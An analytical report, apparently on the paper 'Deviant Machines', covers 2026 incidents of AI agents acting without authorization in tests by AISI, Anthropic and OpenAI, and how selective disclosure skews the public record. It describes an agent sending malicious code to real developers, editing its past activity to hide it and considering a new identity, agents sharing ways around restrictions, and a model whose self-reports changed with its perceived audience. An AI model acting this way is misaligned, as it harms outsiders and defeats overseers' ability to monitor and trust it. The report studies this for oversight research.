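| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are rough guides at best. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because some agents left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Even if the runs had been independent, finding nothing in 44 of them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.6%.

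Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made it seem no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But others behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

Denial prevented the harm. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. The prospect of being caught seems to have encouraged the agent to hide its behaviour rather than stop. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

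In August, AISI was not yet certain whether the agent had fully understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought the website was probably genuine but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. Correction might stop an agent that makes this mistake, but not one that knows its targets are real and gives the harm little weight.

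Anthropic had similar incidents in its own testing, in which Claude models reached real systems after a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic later replayed the scenarios, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They also report that adding signs that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 attack significantly less. An overseer may therefore be able to prevent some attacks by stating clearly what is off limits.

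In the same experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have been harmful when it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent's account of its conduct can therefore depend on who it thinks will read it, so an overseer should not rely on that account to work out what the agent expected or intended.

### A record selected by disclosure

*Deviant Machines* examines 18 incidents from 2026, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Lemieux and Abouzeid included an incident only if it had an accessible first-hand source, such as a company's disclosure, a government report, a controlled study or a victim's account. The paper therefore omits any incidents that no one noticed or chose to publish.

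Suppose two companies each have 100 violations by their AI agents. The first detects half of them and publishes 80% of what it detects, so 40 become public. The second detects 10% and publishes half of those, so 5 become public. A reader of the public record would think the first company's agents were eight times as dangerous, when the only difference is that the first company detects more of its violations and publishes more of what it detects.

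This kind of selection is especially a problem for the argument that detection and penalties deter harmful behaviour. Incident reports omit both the cases where deterrence worked, because the agent considered a violation and decided the risk was too great, and the worst failures, where the agent hid the violation perfectly. A year without reported incidents could therefore mean that penalties work very well or that agents have learned to hide their violations.

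Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that researchers found OpenAI agents using an obscure German wiki in mid-June to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. According to the researchers, OpenAI already knew, and the agents' activity had dropped sharply a day after the company found out. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after the researchers described it, and said it was working on a framework for deciding when to share such cases. But outsiders can find only incidents that leave public traces, so they usually can't detect activity inside a company's own network.

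Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their record can't show how common such behaviour is. Only the AISI report also gives the number of runs examined. The record contains no cases in which agents faced the same pressures and behaved well, so it can't establish that impossible tasks or missing monitors are necessary for an incident or enough to cause one.

The incident reports are much better evidence of what happened than of why. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence in each separately. For most incidents, they were highly confident that an AI agent had carried out the actions. They were highly confident of the explanation for only one of 16 groups of incidents, a group from a controlled economic experiment. Anthropic later changed its explanation of its own incidents, although nobody had changed their mind about which models acted. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational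 failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

Even in a selected record, one well-documented case is enough to show that an expected audit does not always restrain AI agents and that some will attack the audit instead. Comparisons within an incident are more reliable than comparisons between incidents. For example, OpenAI's decision to publish can't explain why never-solved tasks dominated the message board, because the solved tasks were part of the same test.

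Replays provide the missing count of attempts, but they start from a situation that researchers chose because it had gone wrong. An attack rate of 30% or 80% in a replay is therefore weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use. A developer could estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample of its agents' normal work and publishing the sample size and the number of violations. Its reviewers would still miss any violation that an agent had hidden well enough.
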